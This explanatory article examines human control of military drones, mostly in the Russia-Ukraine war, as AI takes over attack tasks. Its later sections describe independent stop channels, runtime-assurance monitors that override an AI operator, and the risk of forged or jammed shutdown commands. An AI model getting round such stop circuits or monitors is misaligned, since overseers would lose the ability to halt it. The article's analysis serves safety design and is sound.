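# Human control of drones as AI takes over their operation

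## How drones are flown and which tasks AI takes over

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. A person can fly it remotely over a data link, software on the aircraft can fly it, or an AI system can take the remote pilot's place and send the commands. Armed forces combine these arrangements, sometimes within a single short flight. How much control a person still has depends on which arrangement is in use at that moment and whether the equipment that carries the person's commands is working.

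Most of what the public knows about AI on drones in combat comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, where Russian jamming (radio noise that drowns out a signal) regularly cuts pilots off from their aircraft. The evidence needs some care because much of it comes from soldiers and from companies with products to sell. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine* that she suspects marketing is behind much of the talk about AI.

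### The parts of a drone system

The aircraft carries a battery or an engine, sensors such as cameras and gyroscopes, a radio or satellite terminal, and a flight controller (or autopilot), a small computer that drives the motors and control surfaces. A strike drone also carries a weapon or, if it is a cheap model, flies into the target and explodes. The control station on the ground can be a room full of screens or just a handset and video goggles, and a crew assembles, arms and launches the aircraft. A data link connects the aircraft to the control station by radio, by satellite or through an optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone.

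These pieces can be very far apart. AP (2026) described pilots of Ukraine's K-2 brigade working from a basement in the Kharkiv region. More than 200 kilometres away, a separate unit checks the drones' batteries, cameras, flight controllers and terminals for SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, then launches them. The pilots then take control and fly the drones for up to four hours, more than 100 kilometres behind Russian lines. The 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment works in much the same way with a drone the size of a small car, and its operators could be anywhere in Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*.

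K-2's pilots watch thermal video of a road, and when a vehicle appears they nudge the stick to make the aircraft dive. The control station converts the stick's position into numbers and sends them over the link to a receiver on board, which passes them to the flight controller. The flight controller compares the attitude the pilot wants with the attitude the gyroscopes measure and moves the control surfaces until the two match. The pilot keeps correcting the dive until impact, using camera video that returns over the link with a slight delay.

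The pilot relies almost entirely on the information that comes back over that link. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank for *The unseen hand* that a remote pilot cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake, and may not know that the aircraft is flying through turbulence or hail.

### Five tasks

Operating a strike drone consists of five tasks: keeping the aircraft stable; navigating, which means working out where it is and steering it to where it should go; finding objects in the camera picture; choosing a target among them; and attacking it, which covers the last stretch of flight and the detonation. Software keeps the aircraft stable even when a pilot dives it by hand. The pilot only commands a nose-down attitude, and the flight controller does the balancing.

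Finding objects and choosing which to hit are different tasks, though people easily confuse them. A recognition program can draw a box around every vehicle on a road even if nobody has decided to hit one. Choosing means deciding to hit a particular truck and not the bus behind it.

A unit can automate one task, such as the attack, and keep doing the rest by hand, and companies in Ukraine sell software for single tasks. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, describes modules smaller than a bar of soap that contain a chip loaded with software and sometimes a camera. Developers work on one function at a time, such as target recognition or the final approach to a target, and fit the module to small quadcopters, long-range drones or gun turrets on ground vehicles. One company, The Fourth Law, sells a vision module for about $70.

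"Autonomous", then, describes a task. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, and it is a better phrase than most in use. CSIS found that Ukrainians often call any uncrewed platform autonomous, and headlines use the word just as loosely. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, wrote of "autonomous attack drones", but the capability he described is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone to its target over the last stretch of the attack.

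### A strike drone that completes its own attack

A pilot flies some small strike drones by radio until onboard software takes over the final approach. VTC News, in *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, described one such flight in January 2026. Scouts had spotted signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots attacked with ordinary drones and lost both to jamming. A third pilot, call sign Lipa, then flew a quadcopter called the Bumblebee to the site. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the picture with a digital map, then Lipa said "locked" and flipped a switch.

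The Bumblebee dived without further instructions. Near the ground it lost its connection to both men. The software kept the warehouse in the frame, adjusted course and speed, and flew the drone into the outer wall, where it exploded. Video from another drone showed the hit, but not whether it hurt anyone.

Software kept the aircraft stable throughout, and Lipa flew it to the warehouse. People found the building with the help of another drone's camera and chose it as the target. The switch transferred only the attack to software, so the drone no longer needed a working link over the stretch where jamming had defeated the two earlier pilots.

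### In, on and out of the loop

A person is "in the loop" if such a system needs their approval for each action, "on the loop" if it acts by itself but they can stop it, and "out of the loop" if they can neither approve nor stop its actions once it is active. Mitchell Bannink, chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, told Marchbank that most civilian drone flying still kept a person in the loop.

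Like "autonomous", the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a task at a given moment better than they describe an aircraft. Lipa was in the loop until he flipped the switch. During the dive he was on the loop, if the Bumblebee would have accepted an order to break off. When the connection failed, he was out of the loop.

A separate set of terms applies to weapons. A remotely operated drone receives the commands for its movements and weapons from elsewhere over a data link. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, engages only targets that a human operator has selected. CSIS, using the wording of the United States directive on the subject, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

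The weapon categories depend on who selected the target, whereas the loop phrases depend on who can still intervene. A drone can therefore be semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it off. In its last seconds, the Bumblebee was a semi-autonomous weapon because people had picked the warehouse, but no one could have stopped it.

### AI on the aircraft and AI at the control station

Software can replace a drone's pilot without running on the aircraft. If K-2 replaced the pilot in the basement with an AI system that received the thermal video and sent the same stick commands over the same Starlink connection, nothing on the aircraft would change. The drone would still be remotely operated, but by software instead of a person.

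An AI operator is an AI system that issues the commands a human remote pilot would issue, whether it runs on the ground or on the aircraft. The Kyiv Independent pointed out that chatbots rely on distant data centres for their computing power, while autonomy is most useful on a drone that has lost its connection to any such place. An AI at the control station can use as much computing power as its owner can afford, but jamming cuts it off from the aircraft just as it would a human pilot, and the aircraft then follows its pre-programmed procedure. An AI on the aircraft is limited to whatever small computer the airframe can lift. It can keep operating through jamming, but the people in charge can't give it orders while the link is down.

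Calling a drone "remotely operated" therefore doesn't guarantee that a human decides what it attacks. In a November 2026 explainer on the autonomous weapons debate, the news site Anews wrote that a remotely operated drone *may* leave decisions about targets and force entirely to a human operator. If an AI at the control station selects the targets and orders the attacks, the aircraft and station together fit the plain wording of an autonomous weapon system, even though every command reaches the aircraft over a link. In an interview for *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), the Ukrainian software firm Swarmer said its goal is to replace all drone operators. Kryzhanivska found no one willing to predict when that shift would be complete.

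### Four conditions of control

Whoever or whatever does the flying, a person controls a drone at a given moment only if four conditions hold together:

1. The person has enough information to judge what the drone is doing and what it is about to hit.
2. The person has enough time to decide and act.
3. The person's command reaches the drone.
4. The drone carries the command out.

Operators can lack information because the video is poor or because of how the weapon works. Anews noted that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Operators also have little time to act in fast engagements. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, an analyst told UNN that AI takes over on long-range strikes when the operator is too far away or cannot respond within fractions of a second.

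Jamming is the obvious reason a command might not reach a drone, but the connection can also fail without enemy action. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now works as an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the example of the Hornet, a strike drone with a Starlink terminal. The Hornet begins its attack with a steep dive, during which the antenna can lose its connection to the satellites and the pilot can lose contact with the drone. El HuffPost reported his account in *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

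A link can also stay connected when the pilot can no longer use it to control the drone. In August 2021, the ground workstation of a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone of the US Air Force, locked up 14 hours into a flight. The aircraft had a program for returning to base after such a failure. But the remote pilot did not cut the ground link, and the aircraft came in too high, missed the runway and flew into the ground north of the base in North Dakota. As Marchbank recounts, Air Force investigators concluded that the aircraft would have been on a normal approach if the pilot had cut the link.

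Even with a perfect radio signal, an operator cannot call off an attack if the drone's software has no function for doing so or has stopped responding. One of UNN's experts worried that a system error in a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could turn it into a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

Lipa had all four conditions up to the switch. After the connection failed, his only control over the Bumblebee was a choice he had already made.

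### What software does on drones in service

Software routinely stabilises drones and partly handles their navigation. In May 2026 The Straits Times' *On the ground with Ukraine's drone forces targeting Russia's battlefield rear* described a soldier using a laptop to program each drone with a target before a slingshot launched it. Zhluktenko said in August that some systems follow a route without human help by matching their camera images to stored maps. VTC News reported that take-off and holding position were also gradually being automated.

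Drones in service also use AI to find objects. CSIS put the average recognition range at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions. The analyst who spoke to UNN in September 2026 saw AI recognition in practically every video of long-range strikes on Russian supplies that Ukrainian units release. The software distinguishes only broad categories. Bondar said it can tell a tank from a human, but that telling a soldier from a civilian "has not been solved".

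AI has taken over the attack faster than any other task. According to Axe, terminal guidance spread on a large scale among small first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, which pilots fly through an onboard camera, from 2025, and among medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot told Reuters that his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without terminal guidance. The software steers the drone only for the final several hundred metres, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*.

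Accounts differ on how common this is. The Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly for the final approach. VTC News wrote in January 2026 that drones flown entirely by people were still numerous and caused most of the casualties. CSIS reported that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. Rapid growth since then would explain much of the difference, but none of these accounts gives a share for 2026. Practice varies even within one campaign. In July 2026, the month of Axe's article, AP found K-2's pilots still starting the dive by hand.

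People still mostly choose the targets. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Zhluktenko said in August 2026 that every system deployed at the time still had significant human involvement, above all in choosing targets.

The grey area is wider than such statements suggest, however. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian airfields and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. The Dnes.bg article *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* relayed Ukraine's statement that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting the targets. People had chosen the airfields and the kind of target,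 but the description leaves unclear whether they had also chosen each aircraft. One of UNN's experts described a similar division of labour, in which the operator guides the drone to an area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target there.

### Where the human part is in dispute

Two cases go further, but public evidence settles neither. New Scientist, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), reported a test from two years earlier, citing a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. 24 Канал, in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, named him as Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the drone maker Aero Center. It reported that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called Terminator mode, with no data link or video, to attack whatever they found. Crews then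 sent ordinary drones to check the result, which he summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck.

If that is accurate, people took no part in choosing the target or in the attack. But no one has published footage or other direct proof, and the conclusion depends on what the crews found afterwards. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) qualifies the claim with "if confirmed". According to 24 Канал, the test remained a single experiment because Ukraine's rules effectively forbid AI from making the final decision to strike.

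In the other case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. NTB, citing The New York Times, reported in *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) that Ukrainian investigators had examined the wreck and those from several other attacks, and believed they could prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. This claim comes from one party to the war. Investigators can identify a drone's chips and software from its wreckage, but it is much harder to tell whether an operator had marked that petrol station before the drone arrived.

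## Commands sent during flight: steering, veto, recall and shutdown

Lipa gave the Bumblebee his last order by flipping a switch. If the connection had held and the software had accepted further orders, he could still have called off the dive, sent the drone to another building or brought it down in a field. A person can give a drone seven kinds of command in flight, from moving the stick to ending the flight permanently. Each needs all four conditions of control (information, time, a command that arrives, and a drone that carries it out), but the condition that tends to fail varies by command.

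| Command | What it does | Condition it depends on most | Can the person undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual steering | Moves the aircraft directly and continuously | The command arrives, because steering needs an unbroken link | Yes, with the next movement of the stick, until impact |
| Approval of each attack | Releases an attack that will not otherwise happen | Information about the target | Only if a veto can still arrive in time |
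| Veto | Stops an attack that will otherwise happen | Time | Usually, by ordering the attack again while the battery lasts |
| New task | Sends the drone to another target, area or route | The drone carries it out, because its software has to interpret the order | Yes, with another order |
| Recall | Brings the drone home or to a holding point | The command arrives, often at long range | Yes, while the link and the battery last |
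| Disarming | Prevents the warhead from detonating while the aircraft flies on | The drone carries it out, because the fuze needs a safe setting | On some fuzes |
| Flight termination | Ends the flight | The drone carries it out, often after other systems have failed | No |

Manual steering gives a person the finest control but is also the easiest to lose, since even a short break in the link can spoil a dive. The other six commands are short messages that can get through even if the link works only for a moment.

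Approval and veto can look identical on a screen. In both cases a person sees a box around a target, such as a truck, and has a button to press. If the person does nothing, or the link fails before the button has any effect, a drone that needs approval will not attack, but a drone subject only to veto will. Jamming therefore makes a drone that needs approval useless, but it leaves people unable to control one that is subject only to veto.

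A person's approval of a target can also be out of date by the time the drone arrives. A dive of a few hundred metres takes seconds, but a flight of 200 kilometres can take hours, long enough for a military truck to leave a car park and a bus to take its place.

Recall can work over very long distances. The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, describes a prototype that sent commands over the Iridium satellite phone network in *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008). Engineers at Edwards Air Force Base in California used it to command a drone flying over Maryland. With such a system, a safety officer could order a malfunctioning drone back to base, or have it circle a set point while people worked out what was wrong. But a small strike drone on a one-way flight may not have enough battery to return, and its crew may not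 want it back with a live warhead on board.

Disarming a drone or terminating its flight can still leave people on the ground in danger. A disarmed drone is still a heavy object moving fast. A terminated drone falls with a live warhead inside it unless someone has disarmed it first. The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia in July never reached the petrol station, but its debris killed three people. Over a town, redirecting the drone to an empty field may be safer than cutting its motors, if there is time to fly there.

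### Whether a veto arrives in time

A veto works only if the whole chain from camera to control surface finishes before the drone arrives:

link delay + noticing + deciding + carrying out < distance to target ÷ speed

As an illustration, suppose onboard software takes over the attack 500 metres from the target. A drone flying at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers that distance in 20 seconds, and one flying at 40 metres per second covers it in 12.5. Suppose also that stopping the attack takes 14 seconds: one second of link delay, six for the operator to notice that something is wrong, five to decide, and two for the operator to press the button and the drone to pull away.

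The operator can stop the slower drone, which turns away 150 metres short of the target after flying 350 metres. The faster drone hits the target 1.5 seconds before the veto would have taken effect. The operator, software and rules are the same in both cases, so a unit that buys faster drones can lose its veto without anyone having decided to give it up.

An operator who needs 14 seconds has time to intervene only if the software on the faster drone takes over more than 560 metres from the target, or if the drone flies slower than about 36 metres per second. But an earlier handover means that the software must lock on to a target that looks smaller and less distinct, and a slower drone is easier to shoot down.

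The operator has the full 20 seconds only if the reason to stop is visible from the moment the software takes over. If someone walks out of the warehouse when the slower drone is 200 metres away, the operator has eight seconds. The test should therefore use the distance left when the evidence appears, which can be very short because people move about.

The link delays an operator's response twice, because the video has to reach the operator before a command can go back to the drone. Over a direct radio link of a few kilometres, the signal's travel time is negligible, but processing the video adds some delay. A geostationary satellite is almost 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal relayed through it takes about a quarter of a second in each direction, not counting processing. The Range Commanders Council ruled out satellites in geostationary and medium orbits for flight termination because of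 such delays, and chose Iridium, whose satellites are in low orbit.

Iridium's basic delay was about 600 milliseconds, but the network stored and re-sent data to guarantee delivery, which held commands up for as long as four seconds at busy times. With a delay of four seconds instead of one, the operator in the example needs 17 seconds, and the slower drone turns away only 75 metres from the target. These measurements come from an old telephone-based system and are a poor guide to the delays of a modern satellite internet terminal, but they show why a safety calculation should use a link's worst delay rather than its average.

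Onboard equipment can respond much faster than the person sending the command. According to the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), most American ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the termination. Range staff must add the delays in tracking, displays and transmission, and the safety officer's reaction time, to work out how far an errant vehicle will travel before it comes down. If the total delay is too long, they can restrict the flight path. A military unit could do the same calculation before an attack, using its own operators' measured times, to find out whether they could veto the attack in time.

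### Why links fail and what a cable restores

Radio signals weaken as they spread out, so in open air, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power at the receiver. The ground can also block them, because the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat terrain, an antenna on a 10-metre mast has a line of sight to a drone at 100 metres altitude out to roughly 54 kilometres. If the drone descends to five metres, that distance falls to about 22 kilometres, and hills, trees and buildings shorten it much further. When a drone dives on a vehicle behind a ridge, its pilot may lose contact with it just before impact.

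Jamming makes commands even harder to receive near the target. A receiver can pick out a command only if the signal is strong enough compared with the noise around it, and a jammer adds noise. Defenders tend to jam around the places they expect the enemy to attack, so the noise is greatest close to the target, where the pilot's signal is weakest and a veto matters most.

Relays and satellites help with distance and terrain, but a relayed link can fail without the people at the control station knowing. In the Range Commanders Council's Iridium trials, the airborne unit could not receive for about three and a half of 104 hours, an availability of 0.966 against the 0.999 that the council wanted. The control station registered only about 70 minutes of those outages, because the airborne unit stopped accepting data before the ground detected the break. For more than two hours in total, a safety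 officer could have pressed the button believing that the link was up. The engineers then had the two ends exchange regular "heartbeat" messages to detect breaks and reconnect sooner, which helped considerably in a single 24-hour test.

The strike at Borysivka showed why a military that keeps losing drones this way would buy software that finishes the attack. Every unit that uses it hits more targets but gives up its veto over the part of the flight that the software controls.

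The pressure also applies well before the last few hundred metres. If jamming begins 10 kilometres from the target, an operator who must approve each attack has to do so 10 kilometres out, probably before the target is in view. The operator can then approve only an area and a kind of object, as in the arrangement that UNN's expert described, so the approval covers things that nobody has seen.

A stop command needs much less data than the live video used for steering, which offers a partial solution. The command is only a few characters long, and the Iridium prototype carried its commands and status reports over a connection of about 2.4 kilobits per second, far too slow for a usable picture. A transmitter that sends slowly can put more energy into each bit, so a short message may get through noise that makes video unusable. A designer could let software carry out the attack and keep a slow,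 robust link for the veto. The operator could then send a veto but would get no picture from the drone, and would need another view of the target, such as one from a second drone like the one that filmed the hit at Borysivka.

Some drones instead trail an optical fibre, a thin glass thread in which light carries video one way and commands the other. Radio noise doesn't affect the light, and the fibre doesn't need a line of sight, so the pilot can follow a vehicle behind a building and see it clearly until impact. The delay in the fibre itself is a fraction of a millisecond. Of the arrangements in use on small strike drones, this one comes closest to meeting the four conditions all the way to impact.

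The drawbacks of fibre-optic control are mostly physical. The spool uses weight that could have gone to battery or explosive, and the length of the fibre limits the drone's range. A small quadcopter could not carry nearly enough fibre for flights of more than 100 kilometres like K-2's. The fibre can snag on branches or wires, and if it breaks, the connection is lost for good, whereas a lost radio link may come back. Recall is awkward because the drone may fly into its own cable when it turns round. Fibre left on the ground can also lead an enemy back towards the crew.

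A fibre-optic cable keeps human control possible to the last metre, but it does not guarantee that a person is in control, since an AI operator could use the same cable. A commander still has to assign someone with the authority and the time to exercise that control.

### Where a stop command has to act

If an AI operator runs on the aircraft and receives the stop command as a message, the command depends on the same software it is supposed to overrule. After the radio picks up the message, the AI's software has to read it, abandon the target and send new commands to the flight controller. If that software has frozen or misreads the message, the drone flies on even though the radio worked.

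A designer can avoid this by giving the stop command its own path. One option is to connect the receiver to the flight controller, which puts a stop command ahead of anything the AI sends. This still depends on the flight controller's software, but that software is much simpler than an AI operator and easier to test. A separate receiver with its own battery and a circuit that cuts the motors or makes the fuze safe depends on even less. The stop command then doesn't depend on whether the AI's software is behaving as intended, or running at all.

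Unplugging an AI operator on the ground stops its commands but not the flight. The aircraft registers a lost link and follows whatever lost-link procedure it has. The Global Hawk crash involved the opposite problem, because the link stayed active after the workstation froze. A person who wants to stop a drone commanded by a ground-based AI therefore needs a way to send it orders without going through the AI's computer.

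Test ranges have to solve this for missiles, target drones and experimental aircraft, any of which may stop responding. The Range Commanders Council's termination standard is detailed, and its main requirements amount to a specification for a stop button that works when the rest of the vehicle doesn't:

- The termination system must be able to work independently of every other system on the vehicle, with its own primary power. A failure elsewhere must not disable it.
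- No single failure within the system may disable it either. Its predicted reliability must be at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, or roughly no more than one failure in a thousand uses.
- The receiver must accept an "arm" command before it will act on a "terminate" command, so that one stray signal cannot bring the vehicle down.
- The signal must be at least 12 decibels, or about 16 times, stronger than the receiver needs, over 95 per cent of the directions around the vehicle. A vehicle that rolls or dives should still hear the command, unlike a Hornet whose antenna loses its satellites.
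- Termination is irrevocable. An aircraft must come down inside a cleared area, unable to glide there or to slow its fall on freely turning rotors.

The system on a drone does not have to contain explosives. The council notes that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of controlled flight.

For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the council wants two ways to terminate a flight. The primary one is an independent system. The ordinary command link must also be able to carry a termination order, but only as a backup, and it must not be able to override the independent system or cause it to fail. A drone operated by an AI needs this same arrangement. People could also send the stop order to the AI, which would presumably carry it out in most cases, but they would not have to rely on that.

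Range safety staff operate the termination console, and the team that owns the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval, so control of the system rests with people whose jobs don't depend on the flight succeeding. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) adds that ranges should check that their own video and tracking instruments are good enough to support a decision to abort, recall or terminate. This check matters a great deal when an AI operates the drone, because a supervisor whose only information about the flight comes from the AI has no independent basis for deciding to stop it, even with a reliable, separate stop circuit.

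None of this binds an army in combat. The termination standard applies where a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system, and the 2018 criteria are advisory and exclude small drones flown under civil aviation rules. A full system with duplicate receivers, batteries and years of qualification tests would make no sense on a cheap quadcopter that is meant to explode, and the council allows exceptions to physical duplication on small vehicles. The separation is still worth copying, and a single extra receiver wired to a cut-off switch would provide much of it. Such a receiver would fall well short of 0.999 reliability, but it would still work if the AI's software failed.

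### Whether an enemy could use the stop channel

Soldiers have good reason to dislike remote shutdown, because a drone that accepts a shutdown signal will accept it from anyone who can imitate the sender. An enemy who learned to do so could shut down every such drone in the air. The Range Commanders Council conceded in 2008 that the simple line-of-sight termination links then in use were open to interference and to unauthorised users.

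Preventing forged commands is the easier half of the problem. The Iridium prototype encrypted its commands and authenticated them by checking a code that only the legitimate sender could produce. It also acknowledged every valid command, so the safety officer could keep sending one until the acknowledgement arrived. Any drone that takes orders by radio already needs this protection. An enemy who can forge a stop command on a badly protected link can probably also forge a change of target, which would no doubt be more useful to them.

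The separate channel adds a danger that steering links don't have to the same degree. If thousands of drones share one code, a single theft could ground them all at once in the middle of a battle. Giving each drone its own code limits the loss to one aircraft per stolen code, but crews then have more codes to manage. A drone that acknowledges commands can also reveal its position, unlike one that only listens.

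Designers can't rely on a termination standard to secure the command. SIST's *Aerospace series* (2026), a draft European standard on ending the flights of civil drones, published by Slovenia's standards body, went to a formal vote in April 2026. According to SIST's description, termination must be independent of the aircraft's other systems, but IT security is outside the standard's scope. A manufacturer could comply in full and still have to decide for itself who may send the command. The American standard for test ranges does forbid hidden features and "backdoor" functions in termination software, and it requires independent checks of the code before approval.

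Jamming is harder to counter than forged commands, because authentication only works on messages that arrive. If a drone shuts down whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can bring it down by jamming the link. If it carries on, jamming prevents the operator from vetoing an attack. Encryption doesn't remove this choice, which someone has to make before launch. A commander may reasonably decide that a drone attacking an isolated trench should carry on, and that one flying over a town should not. The threat of forged commands doesn't affect that decision. It is also a poor reason to leave out the stop channel altogether, because a false shutdown wastes one drone and one attack, while a drone that nobody can stop may kill people who have walked into its path.

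## Limits that hold when no command gets through

Before launch, the crew decides whether the drone will shut down or carry on if jamming cuts its link. The crew can also set where the drone may fly, how long it may search, what it may attack and when its warhead can go off. These settings apply without any further command. The battery also limits how long the drone can fly, with no programming needed.

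| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence (a boundary in the software that the drone is programmed not to cross) | Where the drone can fly and attack | Everything inside the boundary |
| Time limit | How long the drone can search, and so how old the crew's information can get | Where it goes and what it hits before the time runs out |
| Permitted target types | The kinds of object it may attack | Which object of that kind, who is inside it and who is standing next to it |
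| Lost-link procedure | What the drone does once contact ends | Whether that makes sense in the circumstances |
| Arming conditions | When or where the warhead can detonate | Everything the drone does once armed, and the damage a falling aircraft does anyway |
| Battery or fuel | The total distance it can fly | The direction |

These limits fail for different reasons, so it helps to combine them. A timer needs only a clock, which a jammer can't affect. A geofence works only if the drone's position reading is accurate, and a list of target types works only if the software correctly identifies what the camera shows. How well an arming condition works depends on what it measures. A fuze that arms two minutes after launch protects the launch crew but nobody further along the route, and one that arms only inside a marked area needs an accurate position reading, as a geofence does.

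### How much ground a drone can reach

The area within a drone's reach is a rough measure of how much its commander has left to the software:

radius = speed × time left

area = π × radius²

Suppose a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link with 10 minutes of battery left. If there is no wind and it doesn't need to return, it can reach any point within 12 kilometres. That circle covers about 450 square kilometres, more than the city of Kharkiv. A square geofence 2 kilometres on each side cuts the area to 4 square kilometres.

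The area a drone can reach grows with the square of its flight time. A five-minute limit halves the radius and reduces the area to about 113 square kilometres. Requiring the drone to fly home has the same effect. A steady wind moves the circle without changing its size. In a wind of 10 metres per second, the same drone could get 18 kilometres downwind but only six upwind.

A commander can find out what is inside four square kilometres. Scouts or another drone can look at every building, and someone can check whether the family at the farm has left. If the area contains a trench line and empty fields, a commander who orders an attack there has considered and accepted nearly everything the software could do. A circle of 450 square kilometres contains villages and roads that the commander has never looked at, and perhaps friendly troops. An order to attack anywhere in that circle leaves the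 software to determine whether the attack hits a trench or a village.

A larger area also gives the software more chances to make a mistake. With the one-kilometre recognition range that CSIS reported, a drone flying straight for 12 kilometres could examine a strip of roughly 24 square kilometres. Suppose there is one civilian lorry in each square kilometre and there are no military trucks. Suppose also that the software checks each lorry once, with a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a military truck. The drone then has a 21 per cent chance of attacking a civilian lorry. Inside the geofence it would come across only four lorries, and the chance would be about 4 per cent.

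Area is still a crude measure. Four square kilometres of a town centre can hold more people than 450 of open steppe, so the comparison is fair only for similar ground. A small geofence around a place nobody has checked limits the damage, but it doesn't mean anyone has decided what happens inside it. A geofence also needs a time limit because the commander's knowledge goes out of date, which is why legal demands tend to include both.

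### Choosing what happens when the link drops

*UAS Loss of Link (UL2) Standardization*, a study prepared at George Mason University, states that an aircraft that loses its link "becomes autonomous until the link is re-established". This was true even of drones with hardly any autonomy. According to Schroer's *Autonomous Warplanes* (2016), the American Predator and Reaper could do essentially nothing by themselves except follow a preprogrammed route home after losing contact.

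A crew today has five main options for a drone that loses its link. The drone can loiter, which gives the link time to come back but uses up the battery, so it eventually has to do one of the other four. It can return, if it has the energy and the crew wants it back. It can land where it is, which might be on a road or in enemy hands. It can continue with the attack, and then nobody can stop it. Or it can destroy itself, which keeps its electronics from the enemy but sets off an explosion over whatever is below.

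An order to continue when no command gets through can mean two different things. The drone may fly on to a building its crew has already picked, in which case little is uncertain except who has entered since. It may instead fly on to search for a target, which could be anywhere the drone can reach.

Civil operators choose what a drone will do if it loses its link when they plan each flight. Under a United States air traffic rule, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, the procedure should include a route, orbit points, altitudes and places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. In its manual for a survey drone, Topcon offers three procedures and has the pilot choose one every time the aircraft is switched on, because flights differ.

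How a drone carries out its lost-link response can matter as much as which response is chosen. According to a manual from the delivery company DroneUp, the autopilot waits five seconds after losing the link before it turns for home. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. If the link comes back, the drone keeps flying home until the pilot selects "pause", so the crew doesn't automatically regain control when the video returns.

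A sensible rule can also be wrong for the situation. TacLink C2's *Drone lost link fail-safe configuration*, a vendor's guide, says that most drones record their home position when someone switches them on. If the crew then carries the drone 200 metres to the launch point, the drone will return to the wrong place. It will also return to an empty field if a search team moves during the flight. The guide suggests that a drone near buildings hover in place, but says that landing at once may be safest above a scene with people on the ground. Such mistakes are worse with an armed drone, which may bring a live warhead down on whoever is now at the position its crew has left.

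The rule also can't depend on why the link failed, because the aircraft can't distinguish jamming from a hill or a broken antenna on the ground. If a crew picks "continue" because it expects jamming, the aircraft will also continue when a hill blocks the signal.

### A monitor that takes over from the AI

Like a stop command, a geofence shouldn't depend on the AI it is meant to restrain, so separate software should enforce it. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a simple, tested monitor checks a complex controller's commands during flight and takes over when the aircraft is about to break a limit. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 airliner works similarly, running a second controller based on the older 747's to keep the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

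The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid it. For a fixed-wing drone in a level turn, the radius is the speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle. A drone banked at 45 degrees therefore needs about 41 metres to turn away from a fence straight ahead at 20 metres per second, and about 163 metres at 40 metres per second.

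One common design, which Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, repeats the following steps in short cycles:

1. The AI operator sends a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the command would put the aircraft a moment later. From there it simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn back into the permitted area followed by circling.
3. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and ends in a pattern it can hold, the AI's command goes through unchanged.
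4. If not, the software blocks the command and flies the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present position.
5. The AI gets control back once the aircraft is clear. A stricter version waits for a further condition, such as a person's approval.

The fourth step works because the monitor tested the manoeuvre from that position one cycle earlier, before it let the previous command through. As long as the simulation matches how the aircraft really flies, the aircraft always has an escape manoeuvre that the monitor has already checked. None of this requires knowing how the AI works, so engineers can replace the AI without proving the monitor again.

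The best-documented example protects human pilots. The US Air Force has had the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system constantly predicts the path the jet would take if it pulled up at that moment and compares it with a terrain map. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

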